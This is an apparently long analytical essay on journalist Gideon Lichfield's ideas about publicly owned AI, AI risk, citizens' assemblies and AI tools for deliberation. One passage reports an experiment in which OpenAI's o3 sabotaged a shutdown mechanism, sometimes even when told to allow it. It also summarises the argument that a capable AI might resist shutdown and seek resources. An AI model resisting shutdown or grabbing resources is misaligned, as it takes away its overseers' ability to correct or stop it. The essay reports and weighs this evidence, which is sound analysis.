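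- A public utility explains obligation. He argues that regulators can stop a private company from doing harm but can't force it to do good, whereas a public water company may have to pay for sewers as well.
- Libraries explain the principle that everybody should have access, whatever they can pay.

The post office is the least convincing of these for now, because the price of using AI has been falling and many capable models are free to download. CERN is the most convincing, since a laboratory has a clear purpose, its users know what they need, and it doesn't have to win customers from ChatGPT.

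His last comparison is a chain of government supermarkets that sells only healthy, sustainably produced food at cost, with branches everywhere and free cooking classes. The way the food is produced stands for the training data, the food for the models and the shops for the data centres. A big enough chain would change what farmers and manufacturers find profitable, so private supermarkets would start stocking better food too. Better health would eventually repay the cost.

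Lichfield wrote that "no government in its right mind" would do this, then asked whether governments should. Nine months later, New Yorkers elected a mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who had promised five city-owned grocery stores. Five shops might help their neighbourhoods, but they won't change how America produces food. The supermarket argument and the claim that public AI would push private companies to behave better both work only at a very large scale.

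### The money, and what it has bought

Lichfield knew that scale was the weak point. He put the EU's reported $56 million investment in an open European model at less than one six-hundredth of the €30–35 billion that a "CERN for AI" was estimated to cost in its first three years. At the exchange rate of the time, $56 million was about €54 million, so his fraction is right only if those three years cost more than about €32 billion.

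That slip hardly matters, but the comparison is a bit unfair. The $56 million was for making a model, and he assumed it was meant for OpenEuroLLM, a project to build models for European languages. OpenEuroLLM runs on supercomputers that European taxpayers have already paid for, whereas the CERN estimate includes the cost of the computers.

The gap also narrowed within days. At the Paris summit the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, and likened the plan to a CERN for AI. It is a partnership with private investors, so it isn't quite what Lichfield had in mind. Europe's motive also differs somewhat from his. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the EU's April AI strategy as part of a drive for "tech sovereignty", meaning competitiveness and independence, which President Trump's embrace of American technology companies had made more urgent.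 A European company that owned all the computers could achieve much of that without serving the public any better.

Private spending has grown much faster. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI. Lichfield did, however, advise taking the sums promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, with "a giant heap of salt".

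Apertus is the best example of what public money has bought. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model in September 2025. They published the training data and methods as well as the model, covered more than 1,000 languages and respected websites' requests not to be used for training. That is nearly everything on Lichfield's list. On general language tests, the larger version did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1, which was then a little over a year old. This was an achievement for a public project, but unlikely to persuade many people to switch from ChatGPT.

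Other public AI projects have mostly produced plans rather than AI systems. The foundation that Lichfield expected to be launched in Paris became Current AI, with $400 million from backers including the French government and Google. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but building it depends on lawmakers funding it. By late 2026 private companies still made all the leading models. Public projects have produced open, carefully documented models for researchers and for neglected languages, but they have not shown that they can restrain the big companies.

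### Who pays, and who controls it?

The hosts of the Lux Capital podcast asked Lichfield why taxpayers should pay for something that companies already provide. He suggested that private investors might contribute, because public infrastructure would free smaller businesses from dependence on the AI giants, but he conceded, "I think that is tricky." In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier argues more directly that governments are among the few bodies that can afford to train large models. He also argues that paying start-ups to compete is self-defeating, because they rent their computers from Big Tech companies, which often end up buying the start-ups.

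One host, Laurence Pevsner, doubted that Americans would support public AI. He thought people who like their chatbot wouldn't see why they should pay for another, and people who distrust AI wouldn't want the government to have one. Lichfield agreed that it would be harder in the US. He said the fight over a public option in healthcare was an imperfect guide, since many people see that as a replacement for private care, while public AI would be an addition. He thought Europe could go first and Americans could use what it built, much as the rest of the world listens to the BBC. That is plausible for a model anyone can download, but less so for computing time, which European taxpayers may not want to give away.

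A harder problem is state control of the AI's output. The other host, Danny Crichton, imagined an "ideologically neutral" public model, but Lichfield wants one that "encodes certain values". In a government project, whoever won the last election may choose those values. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's idea of neutrality. The same month, Congress took back $1.1 billion from public broadcasting, including money for PBS, one of the institutions Lichfield uses as a model for public AI.

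The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, is even more troubling for his case, because if the government had owned the model, there would have been no company to refuse. Anthropic wanted safeguards against the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. In *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos was disturbed that a private company seemed more concerned about ethics than the Pentagon. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

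Lichfield has no full answer to this question, but he points towards one when he notes that public AI needn't belong only to governments. In 2026 he described it as AI that people develop and control in the public interest. Universities, foundations or a body as legally independent as the BBC could own it. Schneier and colleagues also want the public to help run it, which would fit Lichfield's interest in citizens' assemblies. But the more independent public AI is of government, the harder it is to find the tens of billions needed to pay for it.

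Lichfield learned about public AI largely from people who campaign for it. In his post, he thanks the Public AI Network, a loose group of researchers and policy specialists, for "whatever meagre understanding" he had. The network and Metagov, an organisation that works on new forms of governance, also run the Protopian Prize, a fiction contest that Lichfield helps to judge. Kevin Kelly, WIRED's founding executive editor, coined the word "protopian" for a future that improves by small steps, according to Protopian Prize's *Write the story of humanity's future*. The prize pays $5,000 to the winner in each of its two categories (Schroeder, in *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*, lists some of the other judges). Lichfield was open about these connections and criticised the campaigners for explaining themselves badly, but his post is much better on why public AI would be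 useful than on how it could go wrong.

### Hype and extinction

Lichfield has said very little in public about whether AI could wipe out humanity, and doesn't appear to have published any advice on how journalists should cover the question. He comes closest to discussing it in the public AI post, where he wrote that lots of people think AI could be dangerous "but nobody can agree on exactly how", and described companies as racing towards artificial general intelligence "(or so they hope)". These remarks suggest some scepticism about the industry's promises, but they don't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

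The episode summaries for his podcast don't settle the question either, because they give his guests' views rather than his own. From April to October 2023, he and Lauren Goode hosted Have a Nice Future, where they asked guests whether people wanted the future the guests were building. WIRED's *Explore every episode of the podcast Have A Nice Future* lists conversations about AI with Suleyman, who thought it wasn't crazy to suggest that chatbots could topple governments, and with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thought an AI takeover wasn't inevitable. The singer Grimes talked about letting fans make songs with an AI version of her voice.

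While Lichfield was editor, WIRED's staff were more forthcoming than he was. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The magazine's other podcast responded with an episode called *AI Won't Wipe Out Humanity (Yet)*. Steven Levy, the magazine's editor at large, had complained that it is "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse", in a passage quoted by Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. Lichfield may have agreed, but he didn't necessarily share the opinions he published.

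His later journalism doesn't fill the gap. Tech Policy Press says he writes about technology, policy and geopolitics for Bloomberg and the Financial Times, but its page for him lists no articles. Years after he left, MIT Technology Review took a sensible approach to the subject. For a package on AI hype, it asked 20 people who work on AI safety and governance whether recent setbacks had changed their minds, which tells readers more than another argument about whether such people are hysterical. The group, which included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, remained committed to its cause, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

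### Is AI "just a tool"?

Lichfield said technology is "always just a tool" whose effects depend on people's choices. He was replying to those who expect it to solve social problems, and his view is sound as a warning against that, since a town can't fix a bad council by buying software.

It is less sound as a description of AI. *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (Grace, 2026) recommends hearing the case for taking extinction seriously in podcast form. That case usually goes roughly like this. Companies train an AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training can produce aims that differ from the ones they wanted. A very capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire money, computers or influence, because these help with almost any aim. If it were better than people at planning and persuasion, its makers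 might not be able to stop it. Nobody would have chosen that outcome, so asking who uses the tool, and for whom, would miss the danger.

Some experimental evidence supports an early step in this argument. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when they made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. The models may simply have been confused about which instruction mattered more. That is reassuring about their motives, but it also shows that these models, unlike ordinary tools, have to work out what their owners meant.

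Governments now discuss loss of control too. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting between the West and China, so that humans keep control of the mechanisms of power (Pearl (2026), *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China*). This doesn't prove Lichfield wrong, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 because of nuclear weapons, which nobody thinks have aims of their own. But her proposal does treat AI as a threat that rivals share, not only as something one might use against the other.

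Lichfield conceded part of the point when asked about people handing their thinking over to AI. He said that for many, their employer makes the choice, or the technology is moving too fast for them to notice what they are losing. If people can lose control without noticing, then "the choices we make" explain less than he suggests. He could better argue that people are responsible for what AI does, including the decision to build systems they can't reliably control.

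Lichfield told Lux Capital that he was pessimistic about the short term but relatively optimistic about the long term, because of what happened in the industrial revolution. Factories brought child labour, disease and pollution, and society took decades to respond with labour laws, unions and social security. He expects something similar with digital technology. This is reasonable for most of the harms on his list, such as lock-in, bias and misinformation, because people can live through them and then change the rules. The precedent is much less reassuring if the first serious loss of control can't be undone. Public ownership wouldn't remove that danger, since a government laboratory could lose control of a model as easily as a company could, though it would be easier for a laboratory without investors to stop.

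## Can citizens' assemblies and AI tools give people more say, as Lichfield argues?

Lichfield's interest in public AI is part of a larger interest in how people who disagree can run things together. He told That Business of Meaning that democracy is "shared problem solving". People in a community disagree about plenty, but when they face a problem together, they need a way to reach a decision they will all accept, even if nobody likes all of it. This description fits a town deciding what to do with a piece of land better than it fits disputes over guns or abortion, where what one side sees as the problem is often what the other sees as the solution.

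Voting every few years gives people little say, so Lichfield wants them to take part between elections. He has looked mainly at citizens' assemblies, which require a lot of effort from a small group, and at online tools, some of them using AI, which let many more people take part with little effort.

### How an assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to reflect the population, who study a question and recommend an answer. It puts into practice deliberative democracy, the theory that political decisions should result from fair and reasonable discussion among citizens (King's College London, *Labour's citizens' assembly plan is to be welcomed*).

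A government or a charity first picks the question. The organisers usually invite a large number of people at random, then hold a second draw among those who accept, so that the group matches the population. In Deschutes County, Oregon, organisers contacted 12,000 residents to fill 30 places and balanced the group by age, race, gender and geography, according to ABC News' *Can ordinary citizens solve our toughest problems?* The members hear from and question experts and people the issue affects, then discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, who tries to stop the loudest members from doing all the talking. Finally, they draft recommendations and vote on them.

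Lichfield told Lux Capital that town meetings have always attracted people with spare time who want to make trouble. Choosing an assembly's members by lottery reaches well beyond that group, but anyone can decline the invitation. Even if the organisers carefully balance an assembly by age and race, it will include only people willing to give up several days to discuss public policy.

Lichfield wants assemblies to advise elected politicians. Each would meet on one specific question, with different members each time, and a full-time parliament would take its conclusions into account. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, went much further in *Open Democracy* (2020) by putting a large assembly chosen by lot at the centre of lawmaking. She argued that elections favour people who are rich, confident or well connected, while a lottery gives everybody the same chance of holding power.

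The usual objection to citizens' assemblies is that voters can punish a politician at the next election but can do nothing to someone chosen by lottery. The philosopher Cristina Lafont adds that an assembly's members stop being typical once they have spent weeks on an issue, so the rest of the public has no particular reason to defer to them. Landemore could reply that most voters have little idea how their representative votes either. But Lafont's point is a good objection to any assembly that makes binding decisions. Lichfield's advisory version avoids it, although politicians can then ignore the advice.

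Lichfield pays a lot of attention to what makes politicians listen. He thinks four things are needed: a hard problem that everybody agrees politicians are failing to solve, a commitment from politicians to take notice, public awareness of the process, and a consensus that politicians then adopt. The last is closer to a definition of success than a condition for it, but one can test whether the other three predict success.

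### Ireland, France and Tennessee

Ireland is the standard example in the field, and Lichfield cites it too. He was partly wrong in saying that the country used a citizens' assembly to decide on abortion and same-sex marriage, and that the assembly now convenes every year and is "almost a branch of government".

The marriage question went to an earlier body, the Constitutional Convention of 2012–14, 33 of whose 100 members were politicians. It backed same-sex marriage in April 2013, and voters approved the change in May 2015 by 62% to 38%. The first Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members of the public and a judge as chair, took up abortion in 2016. The following April, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, which was more liberal than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee then reviewed the proposals, and in May 2018 66% of voters agreed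 to repeal the constitutional ban. Both bodies could only make recommendations, because changing Ireland's constitution requires a referendum. Parliament sets up each assembly separately, and none met between April 2018 and January 2020.

The mistake about marriage matters for Lichfield's argument because the Convention included politicians. They heard the same evidence as the other members and could defend the Convention's conclusions to their parties afterwards. Few designs would secure a stronger commitment from politicians. The drawback is that a third of the seats go to people who are practised at arguing.

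An assembly's backing also doesn't guarantee that a referendum will pass. On the day Irish voters approved same-sex marriage, 73% of them rejected another of the Convention's recommendations, a lower minimum age for presidents. In March 2024 the government held two referendums that grew out of an assembly on gender equality. Voters rejected both, with 68% against widening the constitution's idea of the family beyond marriage and 74% against replacing a passage about women's duties in the home with one about care. The government had watered down the assembly's wording on care, so nobody knows how the original would have done. Polls had shown solid support for same-sex marriage for years before that vote, so the Convention may mostly have made nervous politicians willing to do what voters already wanted.

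A public promise isn't always enough either. President Macron promised to pass on "without filter" the proposals of France's climate convention, whose 150 members were chosen by lot. But he rejected three of the 149 proposals almost at once, and his government later dropped or weakened many others. At their last meeting, in early 2021, the members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

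In Tennessee there was no promise. In August 2023, five months after a shooter killed three children and three adults at a Nashville school, a non-profit called Starts With Us brought 11 people together for three days to discuss gun violence. They included a firearms instructor and a teacher who had lost two students to shootings. Lichfield called it a kind of mini citizens' assembly, but 11 people can't represent a state of seven million, so it was a test of whether opponents could agree.

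Citizens' assemblies and AI tools could give people more say. The Tennessee 11 posted eight gun safety proposals online, 30,000 Tennesseans responded, and five proposals won majority support, according to WPLN's *How the Tennessee 11 found common ground on gun safety proposals*. Lichfield recalled that nobody on the pro-gun side was really willing to talk about gun-control laws. But Woodruff (2024) reported in *Tennesseans across political spectrum unite to curb violence* that one of the five proposals would have allowed the temporary removal of guns from people who might commit violence.

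The group invited more than 100 legislators to hear the proposals in January 2024, and ten came. In May the governor signed a law that did the opposite of the proposal on removing guns, barring cities and counties from adopting such measures or accepting money to carry them out. The state's House of Representatives had passed it 73 to 24, according to Ballotpedia's *Tennessee and Wyoming passed anti-red flag law legislation in 2024*.

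Lichfield faults the organisers for not preparing the ground with legislators, and thinks one proposal was eventually half adopted. More preparation might have filled a few more seats, but lack of information wasn't what held back a majority that large. His first condition was unmet as well as his second, because the two sides didn't agree on what the problem was. Adam Luke, a therapist and gun owner in the group, told Woodruff that he got hostile voicemails asking who had elected him to speak for them, which is a fair question that a group of 11 can't answer well.

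### American cities

Lichfield counted one or perhaps two deliberative processes a year in American cities from 2019 to 2024, and about half a dozen for 2026. That is fast growth, but from almost nothing. Chwalisz and colleagues put the worldwide total at over 1,000. Lichfield said it was too soon to know whether the recent American ones would have any effect, but the result in Lexington, Kentucky, is now known.

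Lichfield watched the final weekend of Lexington's assembly in March and wrote about it in a column that also ran as The Renovator's *The Lexington Experiment*. Three dozen residents, selected by lot, had spent several days over a month considering council members' pay and the city charter. Council members earned about $42,000 a year, so one participant said you had to be "rich, retired, or a realtor" to run. The assembly proposed raising the salary to $59,987, the average local wage. It also proposed attendance rules, because council members didn't have to go to meetings, and a review of the charter every eight years by a commission chosen by lot.

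Richard Young runs CivicLex, the local organisation that held the assembly. He doubted voters would want to pay politicians more, and wasn't sure the council would accept the regular reviews. In June the council advanced all three proposals, and on 3 November voters approved them, Snyder (2026) reported in *Lexington voters OK increased council pay, accountability measures, more*. By early December the city had started putting them into effect, according to James (2026) in *Lexington's charter changes to be implemented over the coming year*.

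The Lexington assembly is the best American evidence for Lichfield's view. It fits his conditions fairly well, since councils struggle to set their own pay when any raise looks like greed. Its weak point was public awareness. Young admitted that many residents hadn't known about it, though the ballot partly made up for that by putting the proposals to every voter. The charter reviews may matter most, because Lichfield worries that one mayor will welcome an assembly and the next will have no interest, and Lexington's next mayor will inherit a charter that includes selection by lot.

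Other cities provide less evidence. Fort Collins, Colorado, held an assembly in 2025 about the site of a demolished stadium. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, uses it as one of three case studies to conclude that Americans are ready and willing to take part in well-designed deliberation. This is encouraging about citizens, but Lichfield's harder question is about councils. Akron, Ohio, chose housing, which should be a tougher test than Lexington's because a city can change its council's pay with one vote but needs land, money and builders to provide homes.

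Young has reservations about assemblies, even though his own succeeded. In Futurepolis' *The Lexington Experiment, Part II*, he told Lichfield that it had cost $275,000 for 36 people, or about $7,600 each, and that others were raising $2 million or more. For $2 million, CivicLex could permanently fund a programme that teaches every civics student in the county's public schools how local government works. He thinks assemblies suit hard decisions with few options, and he fears that funders will treat them as a "silver bullet" and then move on.

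For a broad question, Young had used conversations instead. In 2022 CivicLex organised 509 of them about Lexington's future in a single week, and between 10,000 and 15,000 people took part. His staff and city planners then sorted some 15,000 comments by hand.

### AI tools for hearing from many people

One use Lichfield suggests for AI is sorting public comments on proposed rules. American agencies invite these comments and sometimes receive millions. He says software could filter out spam, group the rest by theme, and show officials where people agree.

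As a warning, Lichfield cites the public comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. He told Lux Capital that 12 or 14 million comments had come in and that most turned out to be from bots. The Federal Communications Commission actually received about 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A 19-year-old student generated 7.7 million with software and made-up names. But a campaign funded by broadband companies produced another 8.5 million, largely by using real people's names without their consent.

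Lichfield was right that most of the comments were fake, but bots were only part of the problem. A filter has a fair chance of catching invented names and identical wording, but much less chance of catching a fake comment that uses a real person's name, and a language model can now word every comment differently. Grouping comments by theme also has a drawback, even when they are all genuine. An agency is supposed to weigh arguments rather than count how many people make them, and a summary of what most people wrote could leave out the comment from the one engineer who spotted a mistake in the rule.

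Polis is the online tool behind the Taiwanese platform that Chris Horton wrote about in Lichfield's 2018 issue on politics. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to one another, which makes it harder to start a quarrel. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. It scores each statement by estimating the share of each group that agrees and multiplying those shares.

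Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. Statement A wins 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one, so it has 82% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Statement B wins 70% of each group, so it has less support overall but scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Polis ranks B far above A, so the large group can't determine the ranking by its size alone.

Lichfield explained that this rewards writing statements that others can accept. He also pointed out that only a small, internet-savvy share of Taiwan's population takes part, so the result may not hold for everyone else. A statement can also score well because it is bland. For example, almost everybody agrees that roads should be safe.

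Takahiro Anno tried a third approach, broad listening, which uses AI to collect and group many people's opinions so that a politician can act on them. Anno, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, was 33 when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without a party. His team gathered opinions from social media and the web, and he used them to write a platform. He then put the platform online, invited comments and had AI group those too. One of his tools, Talk to the City, uses a language model to pick out individual opinions and group similar ones. People could also phone an AI clone of his voice to suggest policies, according to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, in a talk archived by SayIt.

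Anno came fifth out of 56 candidates with more than 150,000 votes, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026), though Lichfield remembered about 51 candidates. *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election*, by Anno's team, calls this a record for a candidate in their thirties, but it was only about 2% of the vote. Tang said that independent think tanks had rated Anno's platform above the winner's. Tang co-wrote the book that Anno read before deciding to run, so Tang isn't a neutral source.

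In May 2025 Anno announced that he would stand for the upper house of parliament as head of a new party, Team Mirai, which The Japan Times (2025) called "technocratic" and which would field at least ten candidates. He won his seat that summer, and in February 2026 the party took 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house. It's hard to say how much broad listening contributed to these results. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, stress that he began with no advertising money and no political organisation, but a candidate with an AI clone was also bound to attract attention. Broad listening gave people a better chance of being heard, but Anno still chose which suggestions to adopt.

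Lichfield is cautious about all these tools. He likes to repeat a warning from a speaker at a meeting on democratic reform that "every system can be gamed". Somebody could rig Polis by recruiting friends to vote. With an assembly, influencing whoever writes the question or picks the experts would be easier than tampering with the lottery. He thinks assemblies are harder to subvert than most systems, but that a determined person could probably do it.

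### Deliberation, parties and power

Chwalisz and colleagues have a different worry, that AI could make assemblies quicker but make people worse at deliberating. They say skills such as reasoning, listening and working towards a shared judgement are like muscles, which weaken without use. They judge a tool by what people can do once it is taken away. People who learn arithmetic on an abacus, for example, can still do sums without one.

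AI translation can help an assembly's members without replacing their deliberation. In Esch-sur-Alzette, in Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly worked in seven languages, and AI gave each member a daily summary in their own language after a facilitator had reviewed it. But if AI extracts the members' ideas from the transcripts, they no longer have to sort out those ideas together, a task one facilitator called "the heart of the process". Using AI to sort Lexington's 15,000 comments wouldn't have taken this task away from residents, because planners were doing it. The planners may have learned something from reading all the comments, though.

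The paper has little direct evidence for its metaphor. It cites a study in which people who had used AI for ten minutes on maths and reading tasks did worse once they lost it, but those tasks are very different from the work of an assembly. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that few of these tools have been properly tested and that they mostly have to reason about the likely effects. One co-author, Jorim Theuns, also runs Dembrane, the company whose software produced the summaries in Esch.

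Chwalisz and colleagues are critical of the Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind that reads people's opinions and drafts a statement the whole group might accept. They doubt that this counts as deliberation, because participants don't have to meet. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, which Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided. The experiments are good evidence that AI can help people find a statement they agree on, but they didn't test whether people would be better at finding one by themselves afterwards.

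Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and his co-authors argue that this debate neglects parties, organised groups and power. This is also a serious criticism of Lichfield's approach. Tennessee's legislators had more to fear from gun-rights organisations than from 11 people proposing a reasonable compromise. In Ireland, campaigners had worked on abortion and gay rights for decades before any citizens' assembly was chosen by lot. Anno entered parliament after founding a party, and before the 2026 election its volunteers were recording about 100,000 campaign actions a day on an app.

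A big enough crowd can sometimes force officials to change their plans. Lichfield described how New York, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, invited 5,000 people to a convention centre to discuss what to build on the World Trade Center site. They overwhelmingly rejected all six official plans, and the planners had to start again.

Lichfield knows that power matters. He told That Business of Meaning that politicians of every party gain from the present system, and that reformers can either persuade them first or build a movement to pressure them. He has also noticed that campaign organisers and people who design assemblies have little to say to each other. But his four conditions don't include organised support, and they probably should. An assembly's members disperse when it ends, so someone else has to ask the council a year later what happened to their recommendations.
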